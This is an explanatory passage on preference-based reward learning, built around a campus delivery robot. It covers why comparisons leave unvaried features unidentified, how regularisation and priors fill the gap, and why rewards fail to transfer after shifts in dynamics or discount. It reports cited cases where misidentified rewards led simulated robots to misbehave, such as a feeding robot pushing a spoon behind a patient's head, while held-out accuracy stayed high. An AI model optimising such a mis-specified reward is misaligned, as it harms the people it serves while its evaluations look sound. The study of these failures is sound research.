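# Unasked preference questions and how learned rewards fail in new environments

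## What does a system learn when it asks people what they prefer?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what someone wants by showing that person two possible behaviours and asking which is better. The machine uses many such choices to infer a reward, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. It then looks for behaviour that scores well. Engineers have used the method on robot arms and simulated cars, and language model developers use a version of it to steer the text their models produce.

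In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) observed that most people cannot guide a many-jointed robot arm through the motion they have in mind or give a motion a numerical score, but can say which of two motions they prefer. They also noted that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. A choice between two options gives information only about the ways they differ. If a property never differs between the options, the system does not learn from these choices how much people care about it. This does no harm until the system is used in an environment where that property decides the outcome.

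The true reward scores outcomes by what the person wants, and the system never observes it. The learned reward is the system's estimate of the true reward, inferred from the person's answers or behaviour.

### Routes, features and weights

For a robot that delivers parcels across a campus, the environment is the campus and the rules for what happens when the robot moves. The usual formal description of an environment is a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that weights rewards by when they arrive. A trajectory, such as one of the robot's routes, is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the environment.

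People judge a route by a few measurable properties, called features, such as minutes of travel or metres of lawn crossed. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe how a designer can find these features. The designer lists the aims of the task, asks why each one matters until the answers reach something basic, then finds a quantity that stands in for it. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve the goal of saving time, which a clock can measure, while "avoid tolls" serves the goal of saving money. Passenger comfort is harder to measure, so they settle for a satisfaction score.

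A linear reward attaches a weight to each feature and adds up the results:

R = w·φ

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values for a trajectory, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply item by item, then add". If the robot loses 1 point per minute and 0.5 points per metre of lawn, the weights are −1 and −0.5. An eight-minute route over two metres of lawn then scores −8 − 1 = −9.

The weighted sum is restrictive because it makes the tenth metre of lawn count exactly as much as the first. Shi and Knox accept this because it keeps the computation manageable and the weights readable, and because a designer can always build nonlinear effects into the features, for example by counting only the metres beyond the fifth. They also point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters. Doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change which of two routes ranks higher. The weight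 on a minute can therefore serve as the unit, and the robot only has to learn how many minutes everything else is worth.

Arora and Doshi give the standard reason for having a robot learn a reward rather than memorise good routes, and they credit it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state, can become useless after a slight change in the environment. A reward carries over, and at most needs extending to new states. The method's promise depends on rewards carrying over in this way, but extending them is difficult.

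### What one answer reveals

A preference query asks a person which of two or more options is better. Suppose the robot has the penalty for time, 1 point per minute, but must learn the penalty for crossing lawn. It offers eight minutes on paths, or six minutes with two metres of lawn. The person picks the lawn, so the penalty for two metres must be less than the 2 points saved on time, or below 1 point per metre. Next the robot offers eight minutes on paths, or six minutes with five metres of lawn. The person picks the paths, so the penalty for five metres must be more than 2 points, or above 0.4 points per metre. The two answers together place the penalty between 0.4 and 1 point per metre, and its true value is 0.5.

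Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) state in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that a person who answers without error prefers A to B exactly when w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive, where φ lists an option's features and w holds their weights. What the query can teach therefore depends only on the difference between the two feature lists. Shi and Knox describe each answer as a flat cut through the space of possible weights that removes everything on one side. With well-placed cuts, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ rises as the designer demands more precision.

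Real people slip, hesitate and change their minds, and a flat cut has no tolerance for that: one careless answer removes the true weights for good. Most work therefore treats an answer as a matter of probability. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The probability of picking A rises with A's reward advantage. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 point, and 95% when A leads by 3. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 points to every route would not change the probabilities. Many versions also multiply the difference by a rationality coefficient β, which is high for a careful judge and near zero for one who answers at random. In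 their simulations for *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the underlying reward.

The same formula trains the reward models, neural networks that score text, behind many language models. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot replies. Someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One reply named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the Ramaphosa reply. But the replies differed in accuracy, length and caution, and a single choice cannot show which of these differences led to the preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, in which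 the score stands for whatever the judges were responding to in the cases they saw.

### Beliefs before and after the answers

If answers are only probable evidence, the system needs a way to accumulate them. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of weights before anyone has answered. Each answer then multiplies the probability of every candidate by how likely that candidate made the answer, and the system rescales the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the reward posterior:

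posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

In a small example, the robot considers only two possible penalties for crossing lawn, 0.5 and 2 points per metre, and treats them as equally likely. It asks a person to choose between an eight-minute route on paths and a six-minute route that crosses two metres of lawn, and the person chooses the lawn route. If the penalty is 0.5, the lawn route scores −7 and the path route −8, and the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 73%. If the penalty is 2, the lawn route scores −10 and the probability is only 12%. After rescaling, the robot's confidence in the lower penalty rises from 50% to 86%. The higher penalty keeps a probability of 14% because the person might have chosen by mistake.

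In real applications the weights vary continuously and the posterior has no simple form, so Biyik and colleagues represent it with a large sample of plausible weight vectors. A system can also update this kind of belief from evidence other than comparisons, such as demonstrations, physical corrections, or a reward that a designer wrote by hand. Inverse reward design uses the last of these.

### A change of setting

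A system learns its reward in the training environment and acts on that reward in the deployment environment. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations the system meets in the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that learns from daytime pictures and then runs at night, and a cleaning robot that meets different situations from a delivery robot in the same hospital.

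Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, say that researchers use the term "distributional shift" inconsistently. They separate five things that can change: the starting situation, what the system observes, how its chosen actions get carried out, how the environment responds, and how rewards arise. They argue that a system's good performance under one kind of change does not show that it will perform well under another.

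Sometimes the shift between training and use is deliberate. Ellis and colleagues mention learning a reward in simulation for safety and then using it on a physical robot, or asking people to compare ordinary paragraphs because scientific articles are harder to compare.

One familiar cause of failure under shift is a lack of skill. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes robots that copy demonstrations, make small errors, and drift into states they haven't learned to handle. The delivery robot has a different problem. The ground has changed, but the robot still drives well everywhere and the people it serves want the same things as before.

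None of the robot's training routes had any wet concrete, so nobody asked about it. The robot can measure metres of wet concrete, and its prior gives a 90% chance that crossing it is harmless (weight 0) and a 10% chance that each metre crossed loses 4 points. The answers about minutes and lawn did not change those probabilities. In deployment, the robot reaches a stretch of wet concrete and has two routes to choose from, neither of which crosses any lawn. Shortcut A takes 6 minutes and crosses 3 metres of wet concrete. Detour B takes 10 minutes and crosses none.

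| Route | Score if concrete is harmless | Score if concrete costs 4 per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut A: 6 minutes, 3 m of concrete | −6 | −18 |
| Detour B: 10 minutes, no concrete | −10 | −10 |

The shortcut is 4 points better in the likely case and 8 points worse in the unlikely one. Whether the robot should take it depends on how the robot handles uncertainty that its training couldn't resolve, and on whether it is allowed to stop and ask.

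### Noisy answers, unasked questions and missing features

A learned reward can be wrong for several reasons that are hard for an observer to tell apart. One, discussed below, is that the system never asked people the relevant preference question. This is easy to mistake for two other problems.

A noisy answer misreports what the person wants, through haste or indecision. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for measuring how unsure reward models are, separates uncertainty due to noisy answers (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty due to limited feedback (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more answers to the same question reduces the effect of random noise, but it doesn't help with questions that were never asked. The robot could ask about lawn a thousand times and still not learn what the person prefers about concrete.

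A system may also ask about a feature while the person is paying attention to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that people have limited working memory. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. In the paper's model, people choose as if a feature they are not attending to did not exist. Asking then is arguably worse than never asking, because a system that assumes full attention will treat the indifferent answers as evidence that the person does not care about the feature, and will become confident of something false.

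A missing feature is a harder problem than an uncertain weight, because the system has no weight for that feature to be unsure about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, when the robot's list of things people might care about does not include distance to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over rewards does not solve this, because the robot works out which hypothesis fits best without considering that none may fit. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β, a measure of how rational the person's behavior appears, along with the weights. If the person looks erratic under every hypothesis, the list probably lacks something. They acknowledge that this test can fail, since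 a robot with a rich list may find a hypothesis that roughly fits and treat the remaining mismatch as noise.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to infer preferences from behaviour, treats missing features as inevitable in real demonstrations. Much of the work on preference queries sets this problem aside. Merker and colleagues, for instance, assume that a list of candidate features is already available. The delivery robot example makes similarly favourable assumptions. The robot's list includes concrete, its prior includes the correct weight, and the people it asked about minutes and lawn answered in good faith, so it lacks only an answer about concrete.

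## Why do the answers say nothing about a feature that never varied?

The arithmetic of a single query is enough to show why answers about minutes and lawn leave the delivery robot ignorant about wet concrete.

### One query, then a thousand

Suppose the robot offers route X, which takes 6 minutes and crosses 4 metres of lawn, or route Y, which takes 9 minutes and stays on paths. Neither touches wet concrete. If c is the unknown weight on a metre of concrete, the true rewards are:

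R(X) = −6 − 2 + 0·c = −8

R(Y) = −9 − 0 + 0·c = −9

X leads by 1 point, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks X. Both lines multiply c by zero, so the chance is the same whether each metre of concrete loses 0, 4 or 400 points.

The same thing happens if both routes cross 3 metres of concrete. Each score changes by 3c, and X still leads by 1 point. So the robot learns nothing about a feature's weight if the two options in each question always contain equal amounts of it, even if the feature appears in every option.

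Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put the feature differences straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the general rule easy to read off:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δ)), where Δ = φ(A) − φ(B)

The probability of each answer depends on the weights only through w·Δ. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the collected answers, treated as a function of the weights. If the concrete entry of Δ is zero in every query, the concrete weight drops out of every term, and changing it doesn't change the likelihood. Statisticians call the likelihood flat in that weight.

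A flat likelihood has a simple effect on the robot's beliefs. Its prior gave 90% to "harmless" and 10% to "loses 4 points per metre". Let L be the probability of the answers it has collected, which is the same under both hypotheses:

harmless: 0.9 × L

costly: 0.1 × L

Rescaling the two values so that they add up to one cancels L and returns 90% and 10%. After a thousand answers L is tiny, but it still cancels because it is the same in both lines. The cancellation is exact when the prior treats lawn and concrete as independent, meaning that learning the lawn penalty would not change the robot's probabilities for concrete.

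By contrast, the robot could learn about concrete from one question in which it does vary, such as the choice between the 6-minute shortcut over 3 metres of concrete and the 10-minute detour. If the person picks the detour, that choice had a probability of 1.8% if concrete is harmless and nearly 100% if it is harmful, so the probability the robot assigns to concrete being harmful rises from 10% to 86%.

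Statisticians call a parameter like the concrete weight nonidentifiable. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, uses Philip Dawid's definition that a parameter is nonidentifiable if, once the other parameters are known, the data do not change beliefs about it. This holds exactly when the likelihood does not depend on the parameter.

### Which new choices the old answers settle

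The robot can still handle some new situations. The table shows how much the first option differs from the second in each of four choices. The robot asked about the top two in training and meets the bottom two in deployment.

| Choice | Minutes | Lawn (m) | Concrete (m) | Lead of the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | −3 | +4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 minutes with 2 m of lawn, over 8 minutes on paths | −2 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
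| 12 minutes with 10 m of lawn, over 20 minutes on paths | −8 | +10 | 0 | 3 |
| Shortcut A over detour B | −4 | 0 | +3 | 4 + 3c |

The robot can work out from what it has already learned whether to cross 10 metres of lawn to save 8 minutes, even though nobody ever told it. The difference between those two options is exactly twice the X–Y difference plus the difference from the 8-minute query, so one option must lead the other by 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 points.

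Every training query has a zero in the concrete column, so scaling and adding the queries can't produce the shortcut's 3 metres of concrete. The shortcut is better if each metre of concrete lowers the reward by less than 1.33 points and worse if it lowers it by more, and the collected answers don't determine which is true.

The differences that one can build by scaling and adding the training differences are called their span. If a new choice lies inside the span, enough answers will settle it. If it lies outside, some part of it depends on an unconstrained dimension, which is a direction in the space of weights about which the answers carry no information. Formally, a direction v is unconstrained if v·Δ = 0 for every query. Moving the weights any distance t along v then changes no prediction about any answer:

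(w + t·v)·Δ = w·Δ + t·(v·Δ) = w·Δ

Some dimensions that the answers leave unconstrained never matter, such as a constant added to every route's score. Concrete can matter, because two options in a new environment can differ in how much concrete they include.

The proven guarantees for preference learning are subject to the same limit. Zhu and colleagues show that the error of the best-fitting weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This error is in effect the typical mistake in the predicted lead, averaged over the queries people answered. A mistake about concrete changes none of those leads, so it adds nothing to the error, however large it is. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four options in which a system that picks the best option under the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one. If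 the system instead marks down options that the data cover poorly, the loss in this case falls towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for whole environments. If the routes available in one environment lack a direction that another environment's routes include, even unlimited, error-free feedback from the first environment cannot rule out some wrong weights.

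### Two features that always move together

The robot may be unable to learn a feature's weight even if the feature varies in every query. Suppose the robot also has a colour sensor that counts metres of green surface. On every training route the only green surface was lawn, so the sensor's reading always equalled the metres of lawn. Let a be the weight on lawn and g the weight on green. Four metres of lawn add 4a + 4g to a route's score, so the answers depend on a and g only through their sum. With enough answers, the robot learns that the sum is −0.5, but not a or g separately.

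Then the university paints a cycle path green. Four metres of it contain no lawn and register as 4 metres of green, so crossing it adds 4g to the score:

| Weight on lawn (a) | Weight on green (g) | Sum | Effect of 4 m of green path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +4 |

All four rows fit every answer equally well. A person would think the top row was obviously right, since people care about damaging grass and not about the colour green, but the comparisons don't favour it over the other rows. With the weights in the bottom row, the robot would take detours to drive on paint.

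*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports this problem in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. In that region, the distance to the mouth and the signed position along the line to the mouth rise and fall together. The learned reward used the signed position, which keeps improving as the spoon goes past the mouth, so the robot scored best by moving the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) creates a similar problem in its Lavaland grid world, where two sensors agree everywhere in training but disagree about certain cells in the test.

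Real features seldom agree perfectly, and a few exceptions in the data help. If one query in a thousand separates green from lawn, the robot can eventually work out the split, but it needs roughly a thousand times as many queries as it would if every query separated them. Training may well stop before then. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a small example from ordinary classification, in which the training data control one direction only weakly and some weight in that direction remains after 20,000 training steps. On a test set that reverses the sign of the corresponding feature, the classifier's safety margin shrinks by twice the size of the leftover weight.

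### What assumptions about the weights can add

The cancellation in the first example relied on an independent prior. Without one, answers about lawn can change the robot's estimate of the penalty for concrete. Suppose the designer suspects that people who are fussy about lawns are also fussy about wet concrete. The prior gives concrete a 5% chance of having a high penalty if the lawn penalty is 0.5 and a 15% chance if it is 2. If the two lawn penalties are equally likely, the overall chance is still 10%.

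The single answer in the previous section raised the robot's confidence in the lower lawn penalty to 86%. The probability that concrete carries a high penalty is now 0.86 × 5% + 0.14 × 15%, or about 6.4%. This is lower than before, even though the robot never asked about concrete. Unlimited answers about lawn would reduce it only to 5%.

This is real learning by the rules of probability. *The Bayesian Way* explains that the data cannot change beliefs about a nonidentifiable parameter once the other parameters are known, but can change overall beliefs about it through those other parameters. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, use this effect deliberately, relying on the assumed link between parameters to make the data informative about one that the likelihood does not identify. But the designer supplied the link between lawn and concrete.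 If fussiness about lawns is unrelated to fussiness about concrete, or goes with indifference to it, the robot has changed its belief for no good reason and will report the result as something it learned from people.

Statisticians have disagreed about how to describe such cases. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), a review, reports Dennis Lindley's position that every parameter is identifiable in a Bayesian analysis, because a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. The review finds more information in Paul Gustafson's view, which calls a parameter weakly identifiable if its posterior depends crucially on the prior even with large samples. Gustafson's description is more useful to the designer of a robot about to cross concrete, because Lindley's establishes only that a posterior exists. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) adds that even infinite data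 generally cannot remove the uncertainty about such a quantity unless the prior rules out enough of the alternatives.

A common technical convention also links the weights. Merker and colleagues and Larian and colleagues both limit the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, to 1. Suppose answers in training establish weights of −0.8 for a minute and −0.4 for a metre of lawn. Their squares add up to 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2 for the square of concrete's weight, so that weight must lie between −0.45 and +0.45. This range is symmetric around zero, so it doesn't determine whether concrete is bad or good.

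A weight of −0.45 limits the penalty for concrete to about 0.56 minutes per metre, so 3 metres can never outweigh the 4 minutes that the shortcut saves. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, and the choice appears fully justified.

Now suppose the people had the same tastes but answered less consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rationality coefficient held fixed, less consistent answers imply smaller weights, say −0.2 and −0.1. The limit then allows a concrete weight of −0.97, which makes avoiding a metre of concrete worth almost 5 minutes, so the detour might be right. The largest penalty the robot allows for concrete therefore depends on how consistently people answered questions about lawn. Designers adopt the limit for convenience, and it is hard to see why anyone would endorse this consequence.

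### Zero as a finding and zero as a default

So far the robot has kept a full posterior. Many systems keep only one best-fitting set of weights, and then the gap becomes invisible.

Every value of c fits the answers equally well, so the fitting procedure needs some other way to choose one. Most procedures use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to discourage overfitting. The usual version, L2, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Because c affects only the penalty, which is smallest when c is zero, the procedure gives concrete a weight of 0.0. The weight would be the same if a hundred people had compared routes with and without concrete and shown no preference.

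Merker and colleagues distinguish features that people don't care about from features that people were never asked about. Their robot classifies features by how well earlier teaching covered them. For poorly taught features, it uses a flat prior, which leaves the weight completely open. For features that are probably irrelevant to the task, it uses a prior concentrated near zero. Both priors are centred on zero and differ only in their spread. A system that stores one number per weight keeps the centre but discards the spread, so it can't tell the two kinds of feature apart.

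Reporting the average of the posterior isn't much better. For the delivery robot's original prior, the average is −0.4 points per metre, a value to which the prior gives zero probability because it allows only 0 and −4. With −0.4 in the formula, the shortcut scores −7.2 and the detour scores −10.

When features are correlated, regularisation divides the credit between them in a way that has nothing to do with what people want. The smallest squared weights that add up to −0.5 are −0.25 for lawn and −0.25 for green, so the painted path loses 1 point. If the colour sensor counted in tenths of a metre, its readings would be ten times larger, and the smallest squared weights would put nearly all the credit on green. The same path would then lose 1.98 points, even though people had given the same answers.

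### What fills the gap in a neural network

A neural reward model has no single parameter for concrete that someone could inspect. It has thousands or billions of parameters, which start training at values that are random or inherited from an earlier model. If the answers don't constrain some combination of these parameters, training can leave that combination at its starting value.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies a small network trained on data confined to a subspace, meaning that some directions of the input never occur. Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If an input feature is always zero, those additions are zero too, and the neuron's weight on that feature stays at its random starting value. The trained network therefore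 reacts strongly and arbitrarily when the feature appears. The proof concerns a classifier, but the argument carries over to a reward network trained on route comparisons, because it learns by the same kind of step.

They also find that smaller starting weights or enough L2 regularisation make the network much less sensitive in the unused directions. This is a sensible defence against random reactions, but for a learned reward it brings back the earlier default of treating the unfamiliar feature as harmless.

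Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how small changes to the parameters' starting values affected their final values. Training left the changes almost intact along roughly 3,000 directions in parameter space. Altering the trained network along these directions had virtually no effect on its predictions for new digits, but it affected predictions for images of random noise about as much as altering the network along other directions did. The network was tiny and the noise images were extreme, so the proportions may not hold for large models.

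Large reward models usually start from a language model already trained on a lot of text, so the preferences that reward training leaves unchanged are less random. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical human comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The original language models differed in the same way. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

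Larger datasets reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, though it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. The comparisons must therefore have carried some information about these values, so this is not a pure case of an unvaried feature. It looks more like the nearly matching features above, where the answers constrain a direction weakly and the starting point determines the rest. Qwen, a third family of models, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

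### Why more data and high test accuracy do not reveal the problem

A natural way to test a learned reward is to train it on some of the comparisons and measure how often it predicts the answers to the rest. This test can't show whether the reward scores concrete correctly if concrete never varied in the training queries, because the held-out queries come from the same source and concrete doesn't vary in them either. A reward that treats concrete as harmless therefore predicts exactly the same held-out answers as one that treats it as ruinous.

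Tien and colleagues show how poorly test accuracy can predict behaviour. They trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with answers generated from a known true reward. They also trained a second robot directly on the true reward to see what was achievable.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
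| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing behaviour higher than the successful behaviour, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, improved the robot's performance drastically but test accuracy only slightly. The held-out comparisons therefore contained a faint signal of the problem, but with accuracy at 97%, nobody would have looked for it.

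Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same pattern by comparing reward models with each other. They trained 25 models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports disagreement even among ten models that shared a frozen language model and training data, and differed only in a separately trained scoring layer.

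Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can make the robot seem more certain without teaching it anything about the feature that never varied. Each answer narrows the posterior for minutes and lawn, so any overall measure of the robot's uncertainty keeps falling, and a designer watching that measure would conclude that learning is nearly finished. Choosing comparisons at random doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In one of the grid worlds that Larian and colleagues used, randomly chosen pairs of routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, even though lava carried by far the heaviest penalty.

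*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different ambiguity, between what people value and what they happen to notice. It finds that neither a prior, nor a bigger neural network, nor more passively collected comparisons can resolve this ambiguity on its own. Proofs that preferences can reveal a reward assume the necessary variety. For example, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to recover an equivalent reward. A thousand answers about lawn would make the set larger without making it any more exhaustive.

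A designer with a short list of features can find the gap by looking at the questions instead of the answers. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how poorly past queries cover a proposed comparison, and it uses only the feature differences. The robot could have calculated, before getting any answers, that its planned questions wouldn't settle the choice between the shortcut and the detour. This works only if someone put concrete on the list, and a neural reward model that learns its own features may have no list to check.

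## What can a reward learned in one environment guarantee in another?

At the wet concrete, the delivery robot's shortcut is 4 points better than the detour if concrete is harmless and 8 points worse if it is harmful. Either route may earn fewer points than the best available behaviour, and researchers call this difference regret.

The robot can limit its regret in both cases by choosing at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, its average regret is 4 × (1 − q) when concrete is harmless and 8 × q when concrete is costly. At q = 1/3 both are about 2.7 points, and any other q raises one of them. The training answers can't lower this figure, because they are equally likely in both cases.

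*ExpEvolve* (2026) proves a general limit for agents that search for good programs in one environment and then have to perform in another. If two hypotheses produce identical observations in the first environment, the agent makes the same choices under both. If the hypotheses call for different choices in the second environment, the agent must do badly under at least one.

Other theorems establish when such pairs of hypotheses exist. Most concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers a reward from an expert's actions instead of asking for comparisons. Many also assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the environment and the kind of data.

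### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for every step:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can drive from the depot to the library directly or through a courtyard. The courtyard has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0. Entering the courtyard gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 extra points, and leaving it loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for only 9 and cancels the gain. Someone who watches an expert choose between the two routes can't tell whether the expert's reward includes this bonus.

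*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a different change, which this section calls next-state redistribution. When the reward for an action depends on which state the action leads to, this change raises the reward for some of those states and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

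For example, suppose that in training the robot drives down a slippery ramp. It comes down cleanly half the time and slides into a flowerbed the other half. After training, the robot gets better tyres and comes down cleanly 90% of the time. The table shows three possible rewards for using the ramp.

| Clean descent | Flowerbed | Average in training (50% clean) | Average in deployment (90% clean) |
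|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | −0.4 |
| −4 | 0 | −2 | −3.6 |
| +13 | −17 | −2 | +10 |

An expert who plans by averages uses the ramp equally often under all three rewards, so training demonstrations can't distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under two standard models of an expert who usually but not always picks the best action, the expert's policy determines the reward up to exactly these two changes. If the expert never errs, even more rewards remain possible, because the policy doesn't show how much better the best action is than the others.

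While the robot stays in its training environment, it doesn't matter which of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour it learns, because the same behaviour is best under all of them.

### After a change in dynamics or discount

The new tyres changed the dynamics, the probabilities of what happens after each action. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ between training and deployment, redistribution can give an action any average reward in deployment without changing its average in training. If the dynamics differ in enough states, a reward learned from this kind of data is essentially unconstrained in the new environment.

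The proof amounts to solving two equations for each action. To make the ramp worth +10 in deployment, someone needs a clean reward c and a flowerbed reward f that satisfy:

0.5c + 0.5f = −2

0.9c + 0.1f = 10

The solution is the last row of the table. A solution exists for any target in place of 10, as long as the two sets of probabilities differ.

Skalse and Abate (2024) strengthen this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure how differently two rewards rank the available policies in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that two rewards that fit the training data can differ by the maximum of 1 in deployment, even if the dynamics changed only slightly in a single state.

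A slight change can have a large effect if the reward is large enough. Suppose the clean descent is worth +998 and the flowerbed −1,002. The average is still −2 if half the descents are clean, but +18 if 51% are.

Two rewards can match in one environment and differ in another even when both are small. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 point for each of those landings. Another might take away 1 point for landing directly to the right and give 2 points for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, but if the floor stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second.

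A new discount factor causes similar trouble through potential shaping. If the robot uses the courtyard reward with a discount factor of 0.8, entering the courtyard still gains 9 points but leaving it now loses only 8, which gives the robot an unintended bonus of 1 point. With a potential of 1,000, the bonus would be 100 points, and even changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 would create a bonus of 10. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can again reach 1 after any change of discount factor, as long as the agent's actions make a difference in at least one state.

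These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward fits the data, but not that a learning algorithm would choose it. For instance, an algorithm that penalises large squared rewards would assign −2 to both landings on the ramp. The robot would then value the ramp at −2 in deployment, which is wrong but much closer to the correct value of −0.4 than +10 is. The theorems also attach no probabilities to environments, so a designer can't use them to estimate how often a change of tyres or a move to another campus would cause a serious error.

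They also depend on rewards that take the landing place into account. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. A designer can assume such a reward, but the assumption is false for the ramp, where people care about the flowerbed.

### What comparisons can rule out

Preference queries avoid the problem with the ramp because the person sees where the robot landed. If they compare a clean descent with a slide into the flowerbed, their answer shows which one they think is better.

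Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare every possible piece of a trajectory, including single steps, their answers determine the reward for every step that is possible in the training environment. If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting point, their answers can't rule out potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, which is harmless unless the discount factor changes. The answers also don't determine the reward for any step that the robot could never reach in training.

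This guarantee is much stronger than the one demonstrations provide, but it doesn't cover wet concrete if no route in training could reach any. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer every question many times and make mistakes at exactly the rates that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The mistakes help because their rate shows how much better one option is than another, as when people prefer a clean descent 98% of the time. If people never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the options. A robot that knows only that a clean descent beats the stairs and the stairs beat the flowerbed can't decide whether a 90% chance of a clean descent is worth the risk.

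### Watching experts in more than one environment

Experts in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. The main results assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution. But under this assumption, potential shaping becomes a problem even if the discount factor stays the same.

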